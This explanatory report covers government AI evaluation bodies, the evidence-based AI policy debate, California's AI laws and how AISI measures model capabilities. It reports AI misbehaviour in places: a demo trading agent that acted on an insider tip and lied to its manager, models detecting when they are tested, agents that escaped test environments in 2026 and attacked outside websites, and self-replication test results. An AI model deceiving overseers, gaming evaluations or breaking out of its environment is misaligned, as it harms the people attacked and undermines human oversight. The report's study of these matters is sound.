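# Government AI evaluation bodies and the evidence they produce on AI safety

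## What a government AI evaluation body is

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests AI models itself and reports the results, whether or not it can regulate. The United Kingdom founded the first one in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, and is currently called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Canada, Japan, Singapore and several other countries have their own bodies.

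Staff at government AI evaluation bodies try to find out whether a new model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and how well its protections against such use hold up. Britain's AISI also looks at whether a model might deceive or evade the people running it. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), its founding paper, gives the government's reason for creating it, which was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast progress in AI.

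### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In October 2026, AISI was testing one such model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. The limit on how far a model may trail the leaders and still count is a matter of choice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set it at one year in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

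An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run. An example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Testers can examine it without permission, and no one can recall it. Some open-weight models also count as frontier models under the one-year rule. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did about as well on cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

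An *evaluation* is a planned test of an AI model that yields a recorded result. In one early example, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was originally named, scored a set of language models on 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

A demonstration can look much like an evaluation, and can even produce a number. At the summit where the institute launched, it showed a simulated trading agent, built by the private lab Apollo Research, that acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. The institute said that this was a single example and that it drew no conclusion about how often a deployed agent would do this, so the 70% applies only to one toy setting.

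*Pre-deployment testing* is evaluation of a model before its public release, while the developer can still change it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did this within months of its founding. According to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), the Chancellor announced in that year's Budget that AISI had tested a frontier model before deployment.

A *safeguard* is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. The simplest kind is a refusal, such as when a user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen and the model declines to answer. A model that refuses may still contain the relevant knowledge, so testers assess the knowledge and the refusal separately.

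In the definition of an evaluation body, "itself" means that the body runs the testing programme and answers for the outcome, rather than simply reading what a company sends it. The body can still use outside help, as AISI did when it brought in the security firm Trail of Bits and the company Faculty AI for some of its first projects. It can also "report" findings without publishing them. *Our First Year*, by AISI's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, says that AISI could not release every result because many contain sensitive material. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), from the Associated Press, found that the American centre had stopped making public its reports on how safely certain systems performed. The centre remains an evaluation body as long as somebody outside the testing team receives its findings, but it is much less useful to everyone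 else when it does not publish them.

### Neighbours it is easily mistaken for

Unlike a regulator, AISI neither makes nor enforces binding rules. DSIT stated at the founding that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions, and that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe". Ilott and Leung repeated a year later that the tests are not "government safety certificates". AISI itself cannot stop a company from releasing a model, even after a worrying report. It is easily mistaken for a regulator because in other industries one agency often both tests products and regulates them. The Associated Press gives the example of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards.

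A standards body writes methods and specifications for others to follow. NIST has done this kind of work since 1901, and The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) credits it with setting American standards for data encryption and keeping the country's official time by atomic clock. A standard for AI testing would describe how to run a test properly but would not include the results of any particular model, such as GLM-5.2.

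A company's own safety team may run the same tests as an evaluation body, usually with better access to the model, and the company can hold back a release based on the results. But the team cannot provide an outside check. DSIT noted that in 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Brundage and colleagues make the same complaint about firms "checking their own homework".

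Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors, which are probably the organisations most similar to government evaluation bodies. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an assessment of their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Evaluation bodies mostly examine models, while an auditor in this sense examines a whole company, including how it guards its models against theft, how it uses models it has never released, and how its managers make decisions about safety. DSIT argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, testing whether a model helps with weapons requires knowing what would help. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly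 so that the public need not rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. The two arguments are compatible, and a country could sensibly have both private auditors and a government evaluation body.

Last, there are panels that review published science. At the Bletchley summit, governments commissioned a report on the state of the science of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN contributed to the interim version of May 2024. DSIT planned for the report to summarise the best existing research "rather than producing new material", and the panel does no testing. People confuse it with AISI because AISI provided its secretariat and because the report may summarise AISI's own findings.

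### Two hard cases

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, can both test a model and enforce the law against its developer. The definition allows a body to do both. The Office is an evaluation body to the extent that it runs tests; if it only checked companies' own test reports against the Act, it would be only a regulator. A company has reason to be more guarded with a tester that can also fine it, so combining the two roles may well change how developers behave.

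NIST is harder to classify. It is a standards body, but CAISSI, the centre it houses, does both evaluation and standards work. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security and helping industry to develop voluntary standards. In 2026 the centre evaluated GLM-5.2. Its standards work includes a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, on which NIST is taking public comments until February 2027. It therefore makes more sense to classify each activity than the centre as a whole. CAISSI acts as an evaluation body when it issues a finding about a particular model, but not when it advises others on how to test.

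### Foundings and changes of name

The names have changed often enough to cause real confusion, so here they are in order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The UK turns its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute |
| By April 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, is at work and signs an agreement with the British one |
| November 2024 | The International Network of AI Safety Institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco |
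| February 2025 | The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The American institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| By February 2026 | The Network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| By October 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |

The British institute came out of the summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety and a smaller group of eleven agreed with the leading companies to collaborate on testing. It inherited the Taskforce's research and evaluations. The department kept the Taskforce's other job, finding uses for AI in public services, according to Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023). The American institute followed under President Biden. The Network's ten members are nine countries and the European Union, according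 to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

By February 2026 the word "safety" had gone from all three names. How much went with it differs from case to case.

In Britain the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the change in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair. The new name, Kyle (2025) wrote, better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", a remark that UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* records. That was true of most of the work. The government had also told Parliament that month, in a statement that Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them,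 so the worry about losing control of AI survived the renaming. Research on bias did not fare so well. The government announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as GovInsider reported in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Yet biased outputs had been among the evaluation priorities of 2023, and one of the institute's first published studies dealt with them. A language model giving career advice to a teenager who liked French and history recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when they were less so. (The institute has since changed ministries as well, and now belongs to the Cabinet Office.)

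When the Commerce Department renamed the American centre in June 2025, it used sharper language, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", in an announcement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the renaming as a pivot away from safety. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more hopeful. Its notice by MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, says the core mission was continuing under a new name. Both readings have some support. The centre kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also took on the job of examining foreign systems. Unusually for a laboratory, its current tasks also include guarding American technology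 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The American centre's latest name reveals nothing about its mission. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence"; Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the text. AI researchers normally use the term for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, but the order defines it as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* points out. The centre's description of itself as industry's main point of contact in government has not changed since 2025, except that "AI systems" is now "SI systems". Agencies still apply the order unevenly, according to *Trump's superintelligence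 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), so both terms appear in official documents.

### One test, from arrival to report

AISI described its approach to testing in February 2024, and Ilott and Leung added some detail that November. Together, the two accounts suggest that testing goes roughly as follows, though the middle stages can presumably overlap.

1. The institute picks a model. It said in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to test everything, so it chose by estimated risk, going by such things as how much computing went into training the model and how widely people would be able to use it.
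2. The model arrives. For an unreleased model this depends on a voluntary agreement with the developer. An open-weight model only needs downloading.
3. Automated tests come first. Software fires hundreds of questions at the model on subjects such as chemistry or hacking. The institute calls these tests "broad but shallow": they give a quick baseline and indicate where to dig.
4. Specialists then dig there. In *red-teaming*, people who know a particular danger well spend time with the model, working through scenarios to see what it can do and trying to break its safeguards.
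5. Slower experiments follow for the questions that conversation with a model cannot settle. In a human uplift study, people such as novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a task with the model's help, and researchers measure how much better they do than with existing tools such as internet search. In an agent evaluation, the testers give the model tools of its own, a web browser for instance, and see how far it gets with a longer task on little supervision.
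6. The institute writes up what it found. The developer gets feedback, without any warranty that it is accurate, and decides for itself whether to release the model. Government gets the findings too. The public gets a selection, after the institute has held back whatever is proprietary or bears on national security. AISI also keeps the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody can game the tests, although it has released Inspect, the software it uses to run them, along with dozens of ready-made evaluations that anyone can try.

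## The argument for evidence over speculation

Testing an AI model takes specialists, money and access to the model. Many researchers and politicians think governments should still rely on testing rather than on what experts believe or what sounds plausible, at least when considering strict rules. This position is usually called evidence-based AI policy. Its critics also want evidence, but they worry about what happens while everyone waits for it.

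### Four kinds of support for a claim

There are at least four ways to back the claim that a certain AI model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

*Empirical evidence* is a recorded observation that would probably have come out differently if the claim were false. The best evidence that a model could coach a novice in the laboratory would be an uplift study, run with a harmless stand-in organism, in which novices who had the model did far better than those who did not. An exam score is weaker evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a result in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. A model that could coach a novice would probably score well, but so would one that could answer virology questions and still left novices struggling in the laboratory.

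A *forecast* is a statement about the future precise enough for later events to prove it right or wrong. OpenAI came close to making one in April 2025, when it wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to reach that point "in the near future". A stricter forecast would give a date, a probability and the test for deciding whether it came true.

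A *theoretical argument* reasons from premises to a conclusion without any new observation. For example, someone might argue that novices fail mainly because they cannot tell why an experiment went wrong, that the model can diagnose failed experiments from a description, and that the model therefore removes the main obstacle. A sceptic can attack either premise. Some theoretical arguments are still very strong. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous harm.

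*Speculation* is a claim about what might happen with no observation, checkable prediction or worked-out argument behind it, such as "AI will let any teenager start a pandemic". It may be true, but it gives others no way to check. Attaching a probability to the claim does not make it easier to check. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes such estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

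Bommasani and colleagues use the word "evidence" more broadly, to include historical comparison, simulation and theoretical prediction. They argue that the science of testing AI is immature, so a standard as strict as medicine's randomised trials would leave policymakers with very little evidence to use. Some of the disagreement over evidence-based policy is about what counts as evidence.

### The case for evidence first

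Informed people disagree enormously about AI risk, so a government that simply picks a side may well write harmful rules. Much of the disagreement is about measurable facts, but the companies that hold most of the relevant information will not publish enough of it unprompted. Governments should therefore produce the evidence and delay the most restrictive rules until they have it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists supporters of this approach, including California's governor Gavin Newsom, several members of Congress, the investor Martin Casado, and seventeen academics who wrote in 2024 that "highly committal" policy should rest on risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues are the approach's most thorough critics.

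### Informed people disagree enormously

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with training and a strong record in prediction) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures barely above zero. The participants had months to persuade each other and were offered money for doing so, but few changed their minds.

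Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no government can tell which estimates of extinction risk from AI to trust. A forecaster could justify an estimate by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing sufficiently like extinction by AI has ever happened. A forecaster could also rely on a good model of the process. Astronomers have one for asteroid strikes, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but no one has anything comparable for AI. The remaining option is to judge forecasters by their track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why these are little help with rare events.

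Suppose that forecaster F always states the true probability of an event, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below a floor ε of 1%. F is better by construction, but it would take a huge number of forecasts to show it. If true probabilities run evenly from 0 to 1, F and G differ on only about one event in a hundred. On those events, F's expected lead under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, is of order ε, so its average lead over all events is of order ε². The scores have a variance of about 0.1, and averaging over N forecasts reduces the noise only to about √(0.1/N). F's lead exceeds the noise only when N is of order 1/ε⁴, which is about a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule, the lead is of order ε³ and the number needed is about a trillion. Someone who exaggerates every remote danger can therefore keep a record that looks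 as good as a perfect forecaster's.

The thought experiment undermines confident estimates of the risk, whether low or high. A reader commenting on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be sure that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or would make matters worse, if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, because a liberal state should not do so based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a principle about legitimate government, and someone who thinks the state's first duty is to protect its citizens may place the burden elsewhere. The essay makes a good case that an estimate of "10%" cannot justify a law by itself, but it does not show that the danger is small.

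Governments can also do more than trust or ignore a probability estimate. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence on catastrophic risk and that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts can use tools for handling uncertainty that do not require a single probability.

Measurement may not settle the dispute. A follow-up to the tournament traced many of the disagreements to differences of worldview that go well beyond AI. But a government does not need everyone to agree, only reasons it can show to the people a rule will burden. A test result can be such a reason, even for someone who draws a different conclusion from it.

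### Wrong rules are costly

AI regulation can harm people who have done nothing wrong. A ban on releasing open-weight models, for instance, would hurt every company and researcher who builds on them. A rule aimed at the wrong target can also reassure the public while the real danger grows elsewhere.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They argue that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing information. If a government makes developers register their largest models and the register turns out to be unnecessary, the result is some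 wasted paperwork for companies.

Industry replies that paperwork requirements introduced now will later turn into bans. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. I find their answer convincing for registration and incident reports.

The argument is weaker for compulsory outside assessments, because a process rule that stops a company from releasing a model until an assessor signs off works much like a ban.

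A lack of rules can also cause harm. Casper and colleagues describe a pattern in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industry funded research that cast doubt on the danger, then called for more study before anyone acted. They print three passages with the subjects blacked out, from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI regulation, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages are strikingly similar, but the similarity proves less than it seems to, because people who lack evidence and people who are hiding it ask for more research in much the same words.

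### The disputed facts can be measured

Testers cannot run an experiment on human extinction, but they can measure steps on the way to a disaster, such as how much a model improves novices' performance in the laboratory. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger that a model adds to what search engines and other existing technology already make possible.

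Some harms are much easier to measure than others, and a government that relies only on existing measurements will neglect the rest. Casper and colleagues give the example of social bias. Developers can easily spot and train away a model's openly hostile remarks about a group, while subtler associations remain. Popular tests can also measure the wrong thing. One review they cite found that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability.

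A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings. Unlike shuttles, AI models may also behave differently because they are being tested. By 2025 there was evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so a test may understate what they would do in real use.

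Defenders of measurement can answer that observation and prediction work together. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, long before most of the damage was visible. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject extinction forecasts, support forecasting nearer milestones and measuring how people's work changes when they use AI. So the claim that the disputed facts are measurable is fairly well supported for particular capabilities. It is weakest for failures that have never happened, which worry many researchers most.

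### Companies will not publish enough unprompted

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers in 2024 on how much they tell the public. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models after release.

Companies have a reason to keep quiet about embarrassing failures. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers lost the chance to learn from it. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid putting problems in writing. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that warns companies about engineers describing design flaws in emails, because those emails may later be used in court.

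Yet the companies do publish a good deal, including unwelcome findings that no law required them to disclose. Much of the California report's evidence of growing danger comes from their own documents. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks.

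Outsiders cannot tell what AI developers left out. Tobacco firms' private research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public statements stressed uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI developers of the same motives. Their recommendation, "trust but verify", requires only that someone other than the developer be able to check its claims.

### Governments should produce the evidence

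The evaluator need not be a government. Private auditors, which Brundage and colleagues propose, could do some of the checking, and so could universities if the law protected researchers who test models in good faith. The case for a public body is strongest where a test depends on secret knowledge about weapons. The British government made this argument when it founded its institute.

Testing alone is not enough. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would generate evidence without presupposing any particular risk. The list starts with a public institute and includes registration of large models, outside risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports. By their count, in February 2025 Britain had only the institute, while the United States had an institute and partial proposals for two other measures.

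A government could even use its institute as an excuse, pointing to the research whenever anyone asks for rules. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, but Green knew the method first-hand, having helped to run the company's campaign of delay. One safeguard is to decide in advance which rule will take effect if a test shows a certain level of uplift. People can agree on that rule even if they disagree about whether a test will ever show that result.

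### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, the review of published science that Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes policymakers as facing an *evidence dilemma*. If they act early, on thin evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

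An example with invented figures shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a danger is real with probability p and, if real, will cost $500 billion unless someone acts. A strict rule costs $20 billion and prevents 80% of the loss.

- *Act now.* The government pays 20 whatever happens, and a remaining loss of 100 if the danger is real. The expected cost is 20 + 100p.
- *Wait.* A test costing 1 will reveal the truth, and the government will adopt the rule if the danger is real. But there is a 50% chance that disaster strikes before the result arrives. In the dangerous case the cost is half of 500, plus half of 100, plus 20 for the rule, which makes 320. The expected cost is 1 + 320p.
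- *Wait, with compulsory reporting.* A reporting rule costing 2 brings the answer sooner and cuts the chance of an early disaster to 20%. The same sum gives 3 + 200p.

| Expected cost, $ billion (invented) | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 21 | 30 | 40 |
| Wait | 4.2 | 33 | 65 |
| Wait, with compulsory reporting | 5 | 23 | 43 |

Acting now becomes better than simply waiting at some value of p between 1% and 10%, well within the range of the tournament experts' estimates of extinction risk. Timing matters just as much. If the chance of an early disaster were 10% instead of 50%, waiting at p = 10% would lead to a loss of 17 and be clearly better than acting now.

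Compulsory reporting is always close to the best option in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Casper and colleagues, recommend this sort of policy, one that is useful whether the risk is large or small. Its advantage here depends on assuming that reporting imposes little burden and helps establish sooner how large the risk is.

The example also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations when the stakes are extreme. If the possible loss were a thousand times larger, acting now would be better than waiting even at a probability of one in ten thousand, and no forecaster could justify that estimate over one in a million.

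Governments have relied on calculations like this before. The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned, put the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions at about 1% of world GDP a year, and the cost of failing to act at 5% to 20%. Bommasani and colleagues offer the review as a lesson for AI policy, although Stern could build on decades of climate modelling.

### California's two years of waiting

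In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the largest AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to keep the ability to turn their models off and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. It would also have required outside safety audits.

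Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) explained that the bill singled out models by the cost and computing power used to develop them, when smaller models might be just as dangerous. He wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and cited the US AI Safety Institute as one body developing guidance on that basis. He also insisted that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but did not name any finding that would have been sufficient. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

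Newsom then asked a group of researchers for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, as reported in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). One of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. But in its June 2025 report, the group warned that the chance to set up effective governance might not last, and that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since the March draft.

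The report relies heavily on historical examples. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and its weaknesses remained after it grew beyond that community. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day, yet many of the flaws still weren't fixed. Strong evidence that tobacco was harmful emerged in the 1950s, but the first American warning label came only in 1966 and said only that smoking "may be hazardous". Seat belts are a more encouraging example. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, and by official estimates they have saved over 8,900 lives a year without making cars any less useful.

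These parallels support early transparency and independent checks, but they are all cases where the danger was real. A fair test of early action would also include false alarms, where a government regulated against a harm that never came, but Bommasani and colleagues do not examine any.

The law that followed, SB 53, mostly regulates process. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as a response to the report. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, according to *California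 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026). Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, posted that the law would "help us all have better data" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, although Newsom had criticised that kind of threshold a year before. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that the bill also takes marginal risk into account, since information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can find much the same thing publicly elsewhere. SB 53 left out SB 1047's outside audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported Wiener's prediction that they might return under the next governor.

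In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and attacked outside websites and companies. Amid the public alarm, Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draw up plans for outside evaluators and an emergency "kill switch", both close to parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Campaigners wanted to lower SB 53's high threshold for reportable incidents so that it would cover more events like these.

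Critics of evidence-first policy can fairly say that California waited for something to go wrong. Defenders of the policy can reply that the break-ins fell far short of a catastrophe and that the state now knows more about what its rules must prevent, but neither side can show what SB 1047 would have changed.

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its successors. Further proposals would cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,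 Anthropic releases*. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, as Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported.

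## Measuring what models can do

The independent testing that California is considering would have to establish, among other things, what a model can do. AISI has measured this since 2023, mainly for hacking, laboratory work in chemistry and biology, and long tasks done without supervision. It is easy to read too much into its results, because a model's ability to do harm is only one of several conditions needed for harm to happen.

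### Capability, uplift and risk

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do when the testers make it try. They might tell it to break into a practice network and give it the tools and time to do so. A *behaviour evaluation* tests what a model tends to do when it can choose, such as whether the same model would attack anything without being told to.

*Elicitation*, the use of prompting, tools and computing effort to bring out a model's full ability, takes skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes how staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around one leading model. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, although the model itself had not changed. A low score may only mean that the testers stopped too early, so it is usually weaker evidence than a high one.

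Human uplift studies measure *uplift*, how much a model improves people's success rate at a task. If a share p₁ of people succeed with the model and a share p₀ succeed with only the tools they already had, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. Researchers often report the odds ratio instead, which is p₁/(1 − p₁) divided by p₀/(1 − p₀).

As with the virology exam, a high score does not guarantee much uplift. A model with a low score may still provide it by getting a person past the one step where they were stuck, even if the model could never finish the job alone.

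*Risk* is the chance of actual harm and its severity. Harm requires not only a capable model but also someone willing to do harm, an opportunity, and defences weak enough to fail. In April 2026, AISI found that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were about equally good at hacking. But the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on general release and Mythos Preview was not. Would-be attackers therefore had far more opportunity to use GPT-5.5.

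Epoch AI, a research group, reports that some sceptics think people should calm down about Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 matched it on many hacking tests and caused no catastrophe when it launched. This is a reasonable point about risk, but the lack of a catastrophe is very weak evidence about capability, since attackers may not have tried or their targets' defences may have held. Defences also vary a great deal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that poor security will "almost certainly" give capable criminals and state-linked groups more opportunity to misuse AI.

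### Question sets, agent tasks, ranges and human studies

The cheapest way to measure what a model can do is to ask it a set of questions. AISI uses two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. The questions are hard enough that people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Other language models grade the answers to some of these questions, which makes it practical to ask each one ten times.

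AISI also sets longer written tasks, such as producing a *protocol*, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. A grading model marks the protocol out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. To check these marks, AISI had scientists test some of the protocols in a laboratory.

In agent tasks, the model uses tools. The hacking tasks are mostly *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The result is hard to dispute because the model either produces the right text or does not. AISI sorts these tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to complete them. Apprentice-level tasks require one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience, and expert-level tasks require at least ten.

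Each capture-the-flag task tests a narrow skill, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. A *cyber range* is a simulated network built to test the whole sequence. An early mistake can leave a model stuck, so a model can do very well on single tasks and still fail a range. The US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER (2026), and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have also developed a range, called Stormbreaker, to test AI agents in simulated power systems.

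None of these instruments measures uplift, which requires a controlled study with human participants. In one such study, AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

An odds ratio of 4.7 means that the odds of success were 4.7 times as high with the model, so the success rate rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54%. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with the model would be 82%. The effect is large in either case, though it concerns writing instructions rather than carrying them out.

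In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a language model were able to complete hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. That correlation is weak evidence that the model helped, because more determined novices might both use the model more and do better anyway.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

By late 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models. Its Trends Report brings together the results and compares the best models released in each period between 2022 and October 2025.

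| Task | Earlier models | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | under 5% in late 2023 | over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | under 5% in early 2023 | over 60% |
| Biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | about 40% worse in 2022 | about 60% better |

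The percentages in the last row are relative to the experts' score. Since the experts got 38%, a model that did 60% better got about 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who scored 44% in biology. The first model to beat the experts at troubleshooting appeared in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model that AISI tested did so. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts at diagnosing problems from photographs, for example of bacterial colonies in a dish. This matters for uplift because a novice can photograph a problem without being able to describe it.

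Models remained poor at some related tasks. They could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to assemble the sequences into a finished design, sometimes because they joined them in the wrong order.

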